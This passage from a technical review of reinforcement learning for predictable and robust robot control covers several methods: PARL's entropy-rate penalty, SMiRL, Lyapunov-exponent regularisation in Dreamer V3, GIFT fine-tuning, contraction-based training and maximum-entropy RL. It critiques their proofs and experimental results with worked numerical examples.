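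So $\hat\pi$ also minimises the true entropy rate. The theorem does not cover the combined objective. Training on that objective could settle on a random policy whose entropy the substitute underestimates.

The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, and that under every fixed policy the agent can get from any state to any other and never falls into a fixed cycle. The second condition rules out a gait that repeats exactly, which is the most predictable behaviour, although a little randomness in the physics can restore the condition.

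### Estimating entropy with a learned model

The agent does not know the transition probabilities, so it learns a model of them. Suppose the model's next-state distribution is within a total variation distance $\epsilon$ of the true one for every state and action. If there are $N$ states, the error in $c$ is at most

$$K(\epsilon)=\epsilon\log(N-1)-\epsilon\log\epsilon-(1-\epsilon)\log(1-\epsilon).$$

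With 1,000 states and $\epsilon=0.01$, the limit is 0.18 bits.

Two convergence results build on this bound. First, a critic that estimates future entropy converges to nearly its best possible fit. Second, a policy-gradient algorithm that finds a local optimum of the return also finds a local optimum of the combined objective, with $\hat h^\pi$ as the entropy term. Both results require a small model error everywhere, learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace, and a critic that is linear in its parameters. The neural networks in the experiments do not meet the last condition.

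For continuous states, PARL's model predicts only the average next state. If the prediction errors follow a Gaussian distribution, the entropy rises with the logarithm of the mean squared error, so the agent can estimate the entropy without modelling the full distribution. PARL trains the agent with PPO, using one critic for reward and another for entropy. A delay setting lets the agent start learning the task before the entropy penalty begins.

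The implementation, however, penalises the squared error itself, because its logarithm falls towards minus infinity when a transition is almost certain. Jarne Ornia and colleagues justify this by noting that the logarithm always rises with its argument, but that holds only for single transitions, not for averages over many. Suppose one policy alternates between squared errors of 0.01 and 1, while another always has a squared error of 0.3. The first has the lower average logarithm (−2.3 against −1.2), but the second has the lower average error (0.3 against 0.505). The implemented penalty therefore puts more weight on avoiding large errors than the entropy rate does.

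A variant for average-reward problems adds $k\log P(s'\mid s,a)$ to the reward. This term equals $-k\,c(s,a)$ on average. The resulting reward resembles RPC's without the encoder term, and the variant needs only one critic.

### Grid worlds, driving and simulated robots

Two grid worlds simulate situations in which a robot could avoid uncertainty. In the first, moving obstacles get in the agent's way, and the agent can stop them with a switch, which lowers its reward from 1 to 0.95. Plain PPO leaves the obstacles moving and steers around them, while PARL consistently stops them first. In the second, part of the floor next to deadly lava is slippery, and an agent on it has a 35% chance of spinning in a random direction. PPO crosses this area, while PARL goes around it on firm ground. In both tasks, PARL had a much lower entropy rate than PPO and a similar return. It achieved this by removing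 or avoiding the randomness, so the results do not show that it copes better with a slip or a moving obstacle.

An earlier version of the paper, *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics* (2023), reports results for two driving tasks and three robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The table shows mean returns, with entropy rates in brackets. These rates can be negative because the states are continuous.

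| Task | PPO | PARL, $k=0.1$ | PARL, $k=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 18.88 (−0.88) | 21.05 (−1.43) | 21.03 (−1.51) |
| Roundabout | 29.26 (−0.23) | 28.86 (−0.28) | 17.99 (−2.13) |
| Walker | 2,466 (1.19) | 2,047 (0.06) | 1,073 (−1.90) |
| Ant | 2,459 (0.80) | 2,107 (−0.04) | 1,204 (−5.00) |
| HalfCheetah | 4,151 (1.01) | 4,482 (0.31) | 3,963 (−0.54) |

On the highway, PARL slowed down and stopped overtaking, as RPC did in its driving test. At $k=0.5$ it earned about 8% less reward per step than PPO, but its episodes lasted longer, so its total return was higher. At the roundabout, the same penalty instead made the car drive through fast and at a constant speed, apparently to escape the unpredictable traffic. Its return fell by 39%, and its average episode length fell from 33 steps to 23. The results do not include collision counts, so it is unclear whether the car left the roundabout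 sooner or crashed more often.

The paper's description of PARL's returns as near-optimal, depending on $k$, fits Walker and Ant only when the penalty is weak. Their returns were 17% and 14% below PPO's at $k=0.1$, and less than half of PPO's at $k=0.5$. Ant's episodes nevertheless grew from 735 to 988 steps. The standard Ant task gives one point per step for staying upright, so a return of 1,204 suggests that the robot hardly moved forward. HalfCheetah's return rose by 8% at $k=0.1$, which is small compared with standard deviations of over a third of the means.

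The simulated robots' physics are deterministic, so a deterministic policy has a true entropy rate of zero. The reported rates therefore mostly reflect the learned model's error in predicting the next state, plus any randomness in the policy. DDPG, which has a deterministic policy, still had a reported rate of 4.14 on Ant in a separate comparison. As with TERL, the pressure towards simple movement comes from the limits of a neural network.

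That comparison also included a version of PARL built on SAC, with five training runs per setting. On Ant, PARL at $k=1$ had a higher return than RPC with a 5-bit limit (6,173 against 5,640) and a lower entropy rate (−0.70 against 1.92). On Hopper, its return was lower than that of the same version of RPC (1,557 against 2,457). The comparison does not include plain SAC, so it cannot show how much the penalty reduced return. It also replaced RPC's encoder with one that passes on the whole state, which removes the compression that RPC relies on. Jarne Ornia and colleagues describe the comparison as only qualitative.

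### Predictable to whom?

The entropy rate describes predictability for an ideal observer who sees the full state and knows all the transition probabilities, but a person usually sees less. Suppose the random sensor bit copied by the policy in the earlier example is part of the state and determines the robot's next move. The next bit is random whatever the policy does, and an observer who has seen the current bit can predict the move. Copying therefore adds nothing to the entropy rate, although a bystander who cannot see the sensor could not predict the moves.

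People also have expectations about how a robot will move. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) proposes estimating predictability from demonstrations of the motion a person would choose or endorse for a known goal, and refining the estimate with corrections while the robot acts. By that standard, a strange gait could be unpredictable to a newcomer even if it repeated perfectly and had an entropy rate of zero.

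The PARL experiments had no human participants, so they do not show whether a lower entropy rate helps people anticipate an agent. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied human observers, first by interviewing 9 people and then with 34 participants who watched agents learn navigation and manipulation tasks. The observers made inferences about the agents' goals, knowledge, decision making and way of learning. The agents were still in training, but the results suggest that people try to infer an agent's goals, which the entropy rate does not measure.

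Predictability to an observer also differs from robustness. A car that always drives at the same speed is easy to predict but may crash if its brakes weaken. PARL's experiments did not add observation or action noise at test time or change the dynamics after training. The slippery floor and moving obstacles were already present during training. The results therefore provide no evidence about how well agents retain performance under perturbation. An agent that has learned to avoid slippery floors might even have less practice at recovering from a slip, but the experiments did not test this.

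### SMiRL and familiar states

An older method also penalises unpredictable states but defines them differently. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, reward an agent for visiting states that resemble those it has already visited in the same episode:

$$r_t=\log p_{\theta_{t-1}}(s_t).$$

Here $p_{\theta_{t-1}}$ is a probability distribution fitted to the episode's earlier states. After each step, the algorithm updates it with the new state. The policy also receives the distribution's parameters and the time step as inputs, so it can account for how its actions will change future rewards.

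SMiRL scores a state by how common it is, while the entropy rate measures how uncertain the state is given the previous one. An agent that alternates strictly between two states has an entropy rate of zero, but SMiRL's distribution gives each state a probability of one half, so every visit incurs a penalty of 1 bit. SMiRL would also penalise a robot for walking steadily down a long corridor, because each position is new, even if an observer could predict every step.

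In Tetris, SMiRL has the advantage over entropy-rate minimisation instead. If each new piece is drawn at random, it adds the same uncertainty whatever the board looks like, so the entropy rate while play continues is the same for a careful player and a careless one. SMiRL favours a low, familiar board over a growing pile of blocks. It learned to play with no deaths after 3,000 training epochs, without any reward from the game.

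Berseth and colleagues chose environments that change even when the agent does nothing, because in a static environment an agent can minimise surprise by staying still. An agent that minimises surprise can also miss a calmer place it has never visited. In a maze with pursuing enemies, SMiRL needed an exploration bonus to find the safe room. With that bonus, it accepted more surprise early in the episode in exchange for much less later.

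In the experiments closest to a robustness test, a simulated humanoid had to stop at the edge of a cliff, stay on a moving treadmill, or keep its balance on a pedestal while random forces and thrown objects hit it. Over 12 training runs, SMiRL reduced the number of episodes with falls in all three tasks. When Berseth and colleagues added its reward to an ordinary walking reward, the humanoid learned faster and fell less often. However, the humanoid on the pedestal met the same kinds of disturbance throughout training, whereas the tests of MTC and TERL introduced noise and changes in mass only after training.

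## Lyapunov-exponent regularisation, which keeps nearby trajectories together

Even when a policy's entropy rate is zero, an observer who knows the state only approximately may be unable to predict the robot's position a few seconds later. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, started a simulated Walker several times with its torso angle shifted by at most 0.0005 degrees. The runs had clearly separated after about 50 steps. Their method penalises this separation during training.

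### Stable, chaotic and unstable systems

Suppose the same policy runs from two almost identical starting states, $s_0$ and $\hat s_0$. The maximal Lyapunov exponent is the average rate at which the gap between the two runs grows:

$$\lambda_1=\lim_{t\to\infty}\,\lim_{\hat s_0\to s_0}\frac1t\ln\frac{|s_t-\hat s_t|}{|s_0-\hat s_0|}.$$

A small gap therefore grows roughly as $e^{\lambda_1 t}$. In the earlier balancing example, each step multiplies the gap by $g-k$, so the exponent is $\ln(g-k)$. With $g=1.1$, the exponent is 0.10 with no reaction, −0.22 for the gentle policy and −2.3 for the strong one.

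A system with $n$ state coordinates has $n$ exponents, one for each direction in which a tiny ball of starting states can stretch or shrink. The largest exponent describes how the ball's length changes, and the sum of all exponents describes how its volume changes. Young and Pugeault use the two numbers to classify systems:

| Largest exponent | Sum of exponents | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | Stable: nearby trajectories converge |
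| Positive | Negative | Chaotic: nearby trajectories separate but stay within a bounded region |
| Positive | Positive | Unstable: nearby trajectories separate and their volume grows |

For a walking robot, the best possible Lyapunov exponent is usually zero. If someone moves the robot forward by a millimetre on flat ground, it stays a millimetre ahead, unless its policy reacts to its absolute position. Similarly, a robot that is slightly ahead in a perfectly regular gait stays slightly ahead.

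Young and Pugeault modify Dreamer V3, which had a Lyapunov exponent of 0.1688 per step on the Walker Stand task. At that rate, a gap between two trajectories grows 10,000-fold in $\ln(10{,}000)/0.1688\approx55$ steps. With their penalty, the exponent was 0.0654, and the same growth takes about 141 steps. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the lower exponent delays the separation but does not prevent it.

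*On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses the Lyapunov time, $1/\lambda_1$, to describe how far ahead prediction is useful. It is 6 steps in the first case and 15 in the second. The gap between nearby trajectories grows by a factor of $e$ in each Lyapunov time, so an observer who knows the starting state more precisely can predict further ahead. The exponent is an average for infinitely small gaps over infinite time, and *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that a finite gap need not grow at that rate over a finite period.

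### Measuring chaos in trained policies

Young and Pugeault trained SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3 on seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with three training runs each. For comparison, they measured a controller that takes no action. Dreamer V3 learns a model of the environment and trains its policy on trajectories that the model generates.

Young and Pugeault estimated all the exponents with a standard method by Benettin and colleagues. For each coordinate of the state, the method creates a copy of the system that differs by 0.0001 in that coordinate. Every ten steps, it records how much the differences have grown, rescales them to their original size and sets them at right angles to one another. Without this reset, the differences would soon become too large to grow further and would all turn towards the direction of fastest growth. Young and Pugeault averaged the logarithm of the growth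 over 1,000 steps and repeated the measurement from 20 starting states.

With the passive controller, the largest Lyapunov exponent was zero on every task, so the chaos came from the policies. SAC and TD3 were stable on the three simple tasks, in which they moved a point mass or balanced a pole on a cart. Dreamer V3 was mildly chaotic even on these. On the Walker and Cheetah tasks, all three algorithms produced chaotic motion.

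Chaotic motion does not always reduce the return. Dreamer V3 scored 973 out of 1,000 on Walker Stand despite its high exponent. Young and Pugeault therefore also computed an exponent for the sequence of rewards. This reward exponent was negative on the three simple tasks, including for Dreamer V3, and positive on the Walker and Cheetah tasks. When they varied only the size of a single initial disturbance for one SAC policy on Walker Walk, the total return varied widely, although the policy performed well on average.

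### Fractal return landscapes

Chaos can also make a policy harder to train. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) studies how the discounted return changes when the starting state or the policy's parameters change by a small amount $\delta$.

After $t$ steps, the gap between the old and new trajectories is roughly $\delta e^{\lambda_1 t}$. If the reward changes smoothly with the state, the discounted difference in reward is at most proportional to

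$$\gamma^t\,\delta\,e^{\lambda_1 t}=\delta\,e^{(\lambda_1+\ln\gamma)t}.$$

When $\lambda_1<-\ln\gamma$, discounting outpaces the divergence. The sum over all steps is then finite and proportional to $\delta$, so a small change has a small effect on the return. At $\gamma=0.99$, the threshold is about 0.01.

Above the threshold, the terms grow until the gap is as large as the bounded state space allows, after about $T=\ln(1/\delta)/\lambda_1$ steps. From then on, the two trajectories may have nothing in common, but discounting has already reduced the rest of the return by a factor of

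$$\gamma^T=\delta^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{-\ln\gamma}{\lambda_1}.$$

The change in return is therefore at most proportional to $\delta^\alpha$, with $\alpha<1$. A function that satisfies only this bound can be infinitely steep at a point, so it may have no gradient there for the training algorithm to follow. Its graph can be a fractal, with new jagged detail at every magnification.

When the Lyapunov exponent is 0.1688, $\alpha$ is only 0.06, so $\delta$ would have to shrink by a factor of about $10^{17}$ to make the bound ten times smaller. When the exponent is 0.0654, a factor of about 3 million is enough.

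These are upper limits, and the actual landscape can be smoother. A constant reward, for instance, gives a constant return, however chaotic the motion. The threshold therefore marks where the guarantee of smoothness ends. Wang and colleagues give an example in which the return is as rough as the bound allows, and they expect the same whenever the reward continues to differ between the two trajectories. They also note that if the physics is smooth, the return over a finite number of steps is smooth too, though it can still be very steep.

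To test the theory, they sampled policy parameters around a chosen point and measured how quickly the variation in return fell as the samples moved closer together. The estimate for an inverted pendulum, which is not chaotic, was consistent with a smooth landscape. For the acrobot, a two-link pendulum known for chaotic motion, they estimated an $\alpha$ of 0.43 at $\gamma=0.9$. The landscapes of the acrobot and the Hopper became rougher as $\gamma$ rose towards 0.99.

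### Penalising the spread of three imagined futures

Young and Pugeault could not add the exponent itself to the training objective, because it requires long simulations with the true physics. They used Dreamer V3's learned model instead. This model has a deterministic memory $h_t$, which summarises the past, and a random code $z_t$, which represents what the memory does not determine. The penalty works as follows:

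1. The encoder processes the current state and memory, and the method draws three codes from its output.
2. For each of the three copies, the policy samples an action, the model updates the memory and samples a new code, and the decoder predicts the next state.
3. The method repeats the second step for 15 imagined steps and adds up the variance among the three copies.

If $S_t$ is the set of three predicted states and $H_t$ the set of three memories, the penalty is

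$$\mathcal L^{\lambda_1}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\mathrm{Var}(S_t)+\mathrm{Var}(H_t)\big],$$

and the policy minimises $\mathcal L^{\mathrm{Dreamer}}+\mathcal L^{\lambda_1}$. The penalty depends on whole imagined trajectories, so the policy can accept some spread now to reach a situation in which the futures come together again.

Young and Pugeault call the penalty a weighted term, but their equation contains no weight. Without one, the balance between reward and stability depends on the scales of the state coordinates and the 4,096-unit memory. They did not test stronger or weaker penalties, so their paper has no equivalent of MTC's experiment with stricter targets.

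### What the variance measures

Young and Pugeault treat the variance as an estimate of how fast trajectories diverge after an infinitely small disturbance. But the three futures also separate because the policy samples its actions and the model samples a new code at every step.

The balancing example shows how the two effects combine. Write $\rho$ for $g-k$, and let $v_0$ be the variance among the copies at the start and $q$ the variance that random actions and codes add at each step. After $t$ steps, the variance is

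$$v_t=\rho^{2t}v_0+q\,\frac{1-\rho^{2t}}{1-\rho^2}.$$

The exponent, $\ln\rho$, does not depend on $q$. Suppose one policy has $\rho=0.8$ and $q=1$, and another has $\rho=0.95$ and $q=0.1$. If the copies start from the same point, the variance rises towards 2.8 for the first policy and towards 1.0 for the second. The penalty is lower for the second policy, which corrects disturbances much more slowly.

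A policy can therefore lower the penalty by acting less randomly or by staying in situations where the model is confident. This is consistent with Young and Pugeault's summary that the agent optimises its confidence in future trajectories together with its expected reward. PARL's penalty similarly favours transitions that a learned model predicts well. Dreamer V3's bonus for random actions opposes the incentive to act less randomly.

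The estimate is rough for two further reasons. The imagined futures last only 15 steps, in which a gap grows about 13-fold at an exponent of 0.1688, whereas the measured exponent averages over 1,000 steps. The variance is also estimated from only three samples, which makes it very noisy. For normally distributed values, the standard deviation of such an estimate equals the true variance, although averaging over many starting states reduces the error. Young and Pugeault chose three samples to keep training time close to that of the original algorithm.

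One could separate divergence from randomness by starting the copies from slightly different states and giving them all the same random draws. Any growth in the gap between them would then come from the policy and the modelled physics.

### Exponents, returns and observation noise

The table compares Dreamer V3 without and with the penalty, averaged over three training runs. The last column describes the same policies' returns when Young and Pugeault added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 1 to every observation.

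| Task | Return without noise | Exponent | Return under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointmass | 870 → 881 | 0.0326 → −0.0275 | not tested |
| Cartpole Balance | 979 → 971 | 0.0249 → 0.0231 | higher |
| Cartpole Swingup | 781 → 866 | 0.0149 → 0.0235 | higher |
| Walker Stand | 973 → 962 | 0.1688 → 0.0654 | similar |
| Walker Walk | 949 → 951 | 0.1614 → 0.1405 | higher |
| Walker Run | 646 → 698 | 0.1345 → 0.1106 | higher |
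| Cheetah Run | 738 → 675 | 0.0337 → 0.0283 | similar |

The exponent fell on six of the seven tasks, but only Pointmass became stable. On the other six tasks, the exponent stayed above 0.01, the threshold below which the return is guaranteed to be smooth at the discount factor used. Apart from Pointmass and Walker Stand, the reductions were between 7% and 18%. The table of exponents has no error bars, so with three runs the smaller reductions could be due to chance.

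Under observation noise, the penalty improved the return on four of six tasks, but these gains do not match the changes in the exponent. Walker Stand had by far the largest reduction in the exponent but no clear gain in return under noise. The return under noise improved on Cartpole Swingup, where the exponent rose by more than half, and on Cartpole Balance, where it hardly changed.

Young and Pugeault report returns under noise instead of retention, so some of the gain may come from a better starting policy. The return without noise rose by 85 points on Cartpole Swingup and 52 on Walker Run. On Walker Stand, a robot can earn almost the full return while its exact posture varies chaotically, which leaves little for the penalty to improve. Even so, with noise of standard deviation 0.5, the plotted trajectories stayed closer together with the penalty than with the original Dreamer V3.

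In principle, a lower exponent also does not guarantee robustness to sensor noise. The exponent measures how quickly the system recovers from a disturbance to its state, but not how much of each sensor error reaches the motors. In the balancing example, the strong policy has a much lower exponent than the gentle one but twice the spread under observation noise. A penalty that also makes actions less random or less abrupt could improve robustness to sensor noise without lowering the exponent, as on Cartpole Swingup.

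The same example suggests that a lower exponent should help more with action noise and changed physics, where the strong policy did better, but Young and Pugeault did not test either.

### Using the exponent itself, or smoothing the model

When the equations of motion are known, an algorithm can compute the exponent during training. *Lyapunov Exponent as Physics-Informed Dense Reward* (Andrejev, 2026) did this for an inverted pendulum whose pivot moves only up and down. A second equation tracked an infinitely small gap between neighbouring trajectories as the pendulum moved, so neither the policy's randomness nor a learned model affected the estimate. SAC's reward was the negative of the exponent over the last 0.25 seconds.

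This reward had a trivial solution. If the pivot accelerates downwards faster than gravity, the upright position becomes stable, so the agent can keep falling forever. Andrejev therefore ended the episode when the pivot moved more than 10 cm from the centre. The trained agent caught a pendulum that was already falling and reduced its swing to about 0.01 degrees. SAC also kept the pendulum up when the penalty was the squared angle, but the pendulum moved chaotically over a far wider range. The experiment covered one simple system and did not test noise or changed physics.

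Fang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unraveling and Improving Generalization in World Models*, penalise the learned model instead of the policy. They train a Dreamer-type model with a loss that includes the size of its Jacobian, the matrix that describes how strongly the model's output reacts to its input. They prove a bound on how far an initial error can spread through the model's predictions, and the bound grows with the size of this matrix. The penalty applies to each step separately, so it can also suppress a brief divergence between nearby trajectories that later steps would have reversed.

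Their tests included changed dynamics. They trained agents under normal gravity ($9.8$) and then reduced it:

| Robot | Penalty | Gravity 9.8 | Gravity 6 | Gravity 4 | Gravity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | yes | 967 | 906 | 755 | 679 |
| Walker | no | 967 | 750 | 663 | 381 |
| Quadruped | yes | 972 | 753 | 543 | 401 |
| Quadruped | no | 968 | 875 | 519 | 329 |

Returns under normal gravity were almost equal with and without the penalty, so the differences at other gravities reflect how much of its return each agent kept. At the lowest gravity, the Walker kept 70% of its return with the penalty and 39% without it. But the Quadruped did worse with the penalty at a gravity of 6. The penalty also raised the return in every reported test with noisy, rotated or partly masked camera images. With strong noise over the whole image, the Walker scored 619 with the penalty and 333 without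 it. A Dreamer-type agent keeps using its model's memory after training, so a less sensitive model may have prevented image errors from building up in that memory. Fang and colleagues did not measure Lyapunov exponents, so it is unclear whether the robots' motion became less chaotic.

### Fine-tuning towards one good trajectory

In *GIFT*, Young and Pugeault (2026) replaced the variance penalty with a method that needs no model. They argue that chaos arises because the task reward leaves parts of the state unconstrained. For example, a walking reward might depend on the torso's height, angle and speed, but not on the position of each limb.

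GIFT first trains a policy as usual, runs it from 128 starting states and keeps the trajectory with the highest return as a reference. It then continues training with a new reward. At each step, it finds the reference observation closest to the current one and takes the observation that followed it as the target $\tau(o_t)$. The reward is

$$\hat r_t=\frac{1}{1+\kappa^2\,\|o_{t+1}-\tau(o_t)\|^2},$$

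where $\kappa$ sets how quickly the reward falls with distance. The task reward plays no further part. Trajectories from different starting points should then all approach the same path and follow it in the same order.

The table shows exponents and returns before and after fine-tuning, with three training runs per setting.

| Task | SAC: exponent | SAC: return | PPO: exponent | PPO: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
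| Walker Walk | 0.066 → 0.005 | 976 → 974 | 0.046 → 0.053 | 961 → 904 |
| Walker Run | 0.084 → 0.011 | 759 → 735 | 0.107 → 0.064 | 656 → 635 |
| Humanoid Stand | 0.065 → 0.006 | 937 → 962 | 0.012 → 0.004 | 84 → 13 |
| Humanoid Walk | 0.192 → 0.003 | 920 → 940 | 0.012 → 0.005 | 28 → 4 |
| Humanoid Run | 0.206 → 0.004 | 282 → 346 | 0.010 → 0.006 | 12 → 8 |

With SAC, the exponents fell much further than under the variance penalty, by a factor of 8 to 56, and returns barely fell. Only Walker Run remained just above the threshold of 0.01. Young and Pugeault attribute the higher humanoid returns to fewer falls.

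They report that PPO's exponent also fell by about an order of magnitude, but their figures show a fall by a factor of about 3 at most, and a rise on Walker Walk. On the humanoid tasks, PPO had learned almost nothing, and fine-tuning removed most of the little return it had. Its exponents there were low even before fine-tuning, probably because the trajectories of a robot that has fallen over have few ways to diverge. A low exponent is therefore informative only alongside the return.

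Young and Pugeault warn that a policy may converge poorly if it starts far from the states that produced the reference trajectory. That could matter under changed dynamics, since a heavier robot might be unable to follow that trajectory. GIFT's tests cover small changes to the starting state, but not continual noise or changed physics.

### Contraction

Contraction theory sets a stricter condition than a negative exponent. The exponent is a long-run average, so gaps may grow in some states if they shrink enough in others. A contracting system closes small gaps everywhere, at no less than a fixed rate. A state-dependent matrix $M(x)$ defines how to measure the gap $\delta x$:

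$$V=\delta x^\top M(x)\,\delta x,\qquad \dot V\le-2\lambda V.$$

Here $\dot V$ is the rate of change of $V$, and $\lambda>0$ is the contraction rate. If the eigenvalues of $M$ lie between $\underline m$ and $\overline m$, the ordinary distance satisfies

$$\|\delta x(t)\|\le\sqrt{\overline m/\underline m}\;\|\delta x(0)\|\,e^{-\lambda t}.$$

The square root allows the ordinary distance to grow briefly before it shrinks, as it may when a robot has to swing a leg out to recover its balance.

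*Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (Cho, Tsukamoto and Tran, 2025) describes a method that trains a network to produce $M$ and uses it in the reward for following a given path, $1/(1+\delta x^\top M\delta x)$. GIFT's reward has the same form but uses a fixed measure of distance. Cho et al. prove that if some contracting policy exists, the policy that maximises their reward always returns to the path eventually, and that it does so at an exponential rate if the discount factor is low enough. These results apply to a perfectly optimised policy, which a neural network only approximates.

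Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2026), in *ContractionPPO*, apply the idea to a four-legged robot. A second network learns $M$ alongside the PPO policy, and a penalty applies whenever the measured gap to the desired motion shrinks too slowly. The robot needs this network only during training. In a handstand test on a platform, ContractionPPO kept the robot within a set area, while under plain PPO and two other learned controllers the robot left the area and failed to stay on the platform. Zinage and colleagues also report stable behaviour in strong wind, which was absent from training. Cho and colleagues criticise one method that gives PPO a contraction penalty as an auxiliary reward, because it does not formally justify that optimising this reward produces a contracting policy.

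Contraction can also appear without a penalty. In *From Prior to Pro*, Sun and Song (2026) took robot policies trained on human demonstrations and fine-tuned them with a reward only for success. They compared pairs of runs from nearby starting states and found that the distance between the runs stayed smaller and steadier after fine-tuning. When they disturbed the actions with a probability of 0.1 to 0.9 per decision, the fine-tuned policy's success rate fell more gradually than the original policy's. The work on Lyapunov exponents lacks this kind of action-noise test. But fine-tuning also improved the policy's general skill, so the experiment cannot show how much of the robustness came from contraction.

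## Maximum-entropy learning, which seeks robustness through randomness

GIFT pulls every trajectory towards one good path, whereas maximum-entropy learning rewards the policy for acting randomly, as SAC does through its entropy bonus, so the agent practises many ways of doing a task. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, trained a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a goal and then put a barrier in the way. With almost no entropy bonus, the arm had learned a single route and nearly always hit the barrier. With a larger bonus, it had learned many routes, some of which still worked.

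### An adversary who changes the rewards

Eysenbach and Levine also proved a theorem about such policies. It builds on a simpler result about rewards, an idea that *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) had already explored. Suppose an adversary knows the policy and can cut the reward of each action $a$ by $\Delta(a)$, where a negative cut is an increase. The cuts must stay within a budget $\varepsilon$:

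$$\ln\sum_a e^{\Delta(a)}\le\varepsilon.$$

For any policy, the average loss then satisfies

$$\sum_a\pi(a)\,\Delta(a)\;\le\;\varepsilon-\mathcal H(\pi).$$

If a policy always takes the same action, the adversary can use its whole budget to cut the reward for that action. Against a random policy, it has to spread the cuts across several actions, so each nat of entropy reduces the worst-case loss by one point.

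Eysenbach and Levine illustrate the result with two actions with rewards of 2 and 1. With a budget of $\ln 2=0.69$, the adversary can reduce the reward for always taking the better action to 1.31. A policy that takes the better action 73% of the time earns only 1.73 without an adversary, but the adversary can reduce this by at most 0.11, so its guaranteed reward is 1.62. This policy maximises reward plus entropy at a temperature of 1.

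Their printed result leaves out $\varepsilon$ and sets the worst-case reward equal to reward plus entropy. In this example that gives 2.31, more than either action is worth. They conclude that maximum-entropy learning is not robust with respect to the reward it trains on. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) reach the opposite conclusion in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* by measuring randomness as the KL divergence from a reference policy. With a uniform reference, this divergence equals a constant minus the entropy, and the constant makes the guarantee cover the original reward. In their version, a higher temperature also protects against larger cuts to the reward.

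### From changed rewards to changed physics

For changed dynamics, let $p$ be the physics during training and $\tilde p$ the adversary's version. Eysenbach and Levine measure the change over an episode as

$$d=\sum_t\ln\iint\frac{p(s'\mid s_t,a')}{\tilde p(s'\mid s_t,a')}\,da'\,ds'.$$

The adversary may choose any $\tilde p$ for which the average of $d$ over the policy's training episodes is at most $\varepsilon$. The measure $d$ is large when $\tilde p$ makes normal transitions very unlikely.

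The main step of the proof turns changed physics into changed rewards. It weights each training episode by how much more or less likely the new physics makes it. Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, then gives for positive rewards and episodes of $T$ steps

$$\ln\mathbb E_{\tilde p}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\ge\ln T+\mathbb E_p\Big[\sum_t\Big(\frac1T\ln r_t-\Delta_t\Big)\Big],\qquad \Delta_t=\ln\frac{p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{\tilde p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}.$$

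Since $\Delta_t$ enters in the same way as a cut in reward, the earlier inequality applies again, this time to the action and the next state together:

$$\mathbb E_{\tilde p}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\ge T\exp\Big(\mathbb E_p\Big[\sum_t\Big(\frac1T\ln r_t+\mathcal H(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)+\mathcal H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\Big)\Big]-\varepsilon\Big).$$

The printed theorem again lacks the $-\varepsilon$, because the proof drops it when moving the constraint into the objective. A simple case shows that the term is necessary. Suppose every step gives a reward of 1, an episode lasts ten steps, the policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and each action leads to a fixed next state. The return is 10 under any dynamics, or 16.9 with the entropy bonus, which the printed theorem also counts. The printed bound is $10\times2^{10}=10{,}240$. The corrected bound is at most 10, because even the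 original dynamics use $10\ln2$ of the budget $\varepsilon$.

For a fixed budget, the same policy maximises the bound with or without the correction. An extra nat of action entropy over the episode still multiplies the guaranteed return by $e$, about 2.7, if the other terms stay the same.

### Limits of the guarantee

This guarantee requires training on the "pessimistic" reward inside the bound instead of the ordinary one. In an episode of 1,000 steps, its factor of $1/T$ has the same effect as training on $\ln r$ with a temperature of 1,000, whereas SAC's temperature in the TERL experiments started at 0.1. Eysenbach and Levine stress that robustness requires a relatively large entropy weight. The pessimistic reward also rewards the agent for visiting states where the next state is uncertain, which PARL penalises. This bonus can be ignored only if the physics is equally random everywhere.

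The theorem does not cover a heavier body in a deterministic simulator. Deterministic physics with continuous states violates the assumption of finite entropy, and $d$ is infinite because the extra mass makes the normal transitions impossible. The theorem also does not cover observation noise, because the policy in the proof always sees the true state. Eysenbach and Levine add that their set of disturbances differs from the standard sets in robust control, and that maximum-entropy learning may not protect against the standard ones.

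Their experiments nevertheless found robustness beyond these conditions. When they changed the masses of simulated robots, maximum-entropy learning with a large entropy weight did at least as well as two methods designed for robustness. When they displaced the puck 20 steps into an episode, only the policy with the largest entropy weight handled large shifts, although all the policies did well without a disturbance. In a peg-insertion task, they searched for the worst hole position. Both kinds of policy succeeded almost every time for small shifts, but only the maximum-entropy policy did at 1.5 and 2 cm.

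One test introduced a sensor error by shifting a button's position in the observations without moving the button itself, and the maximum-entropy policy again did better. However, a constant offset differs from noise that changes at every step.

Adding noise to a policy after training does not have the same effect as maximum-entropy training. In a navigation task, added noise helped an ordinary policy get around a new obstacle but also pushed the policy into high-cost areas. The maximum-entropy policy had learned to act less randomly near those areas.

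### A walkway beside a cliff

A small example shows why practising varied actions can keep a policy away from danger. A moving walkway carries a robot forward for ten steps in one of two lanes. At each step the robot leans left, leans right or stands upright. All three are harmless in the inner lane. The outer lane gives 2 points more, but it runs along a cliff, so leaning right there is fatal.

An ordinary learner takes the outer lane and never leans right. A maximum-entropy learner can vary among three actions in the inner lane but only two in the outer one. Over ten steps, the extra action adds $10\ln(3/2)=4.05$ nats of entropy, so the inner lane is the better choice at any temperature above 0.49. Suppose noise at test time replaces 5% of the robot's actions with a lean to the right. The robot then falls in 40% of episodes in the outer lane and never falls in the inner lane. The inner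 lane protects the robot even if it no longer acts randomly.

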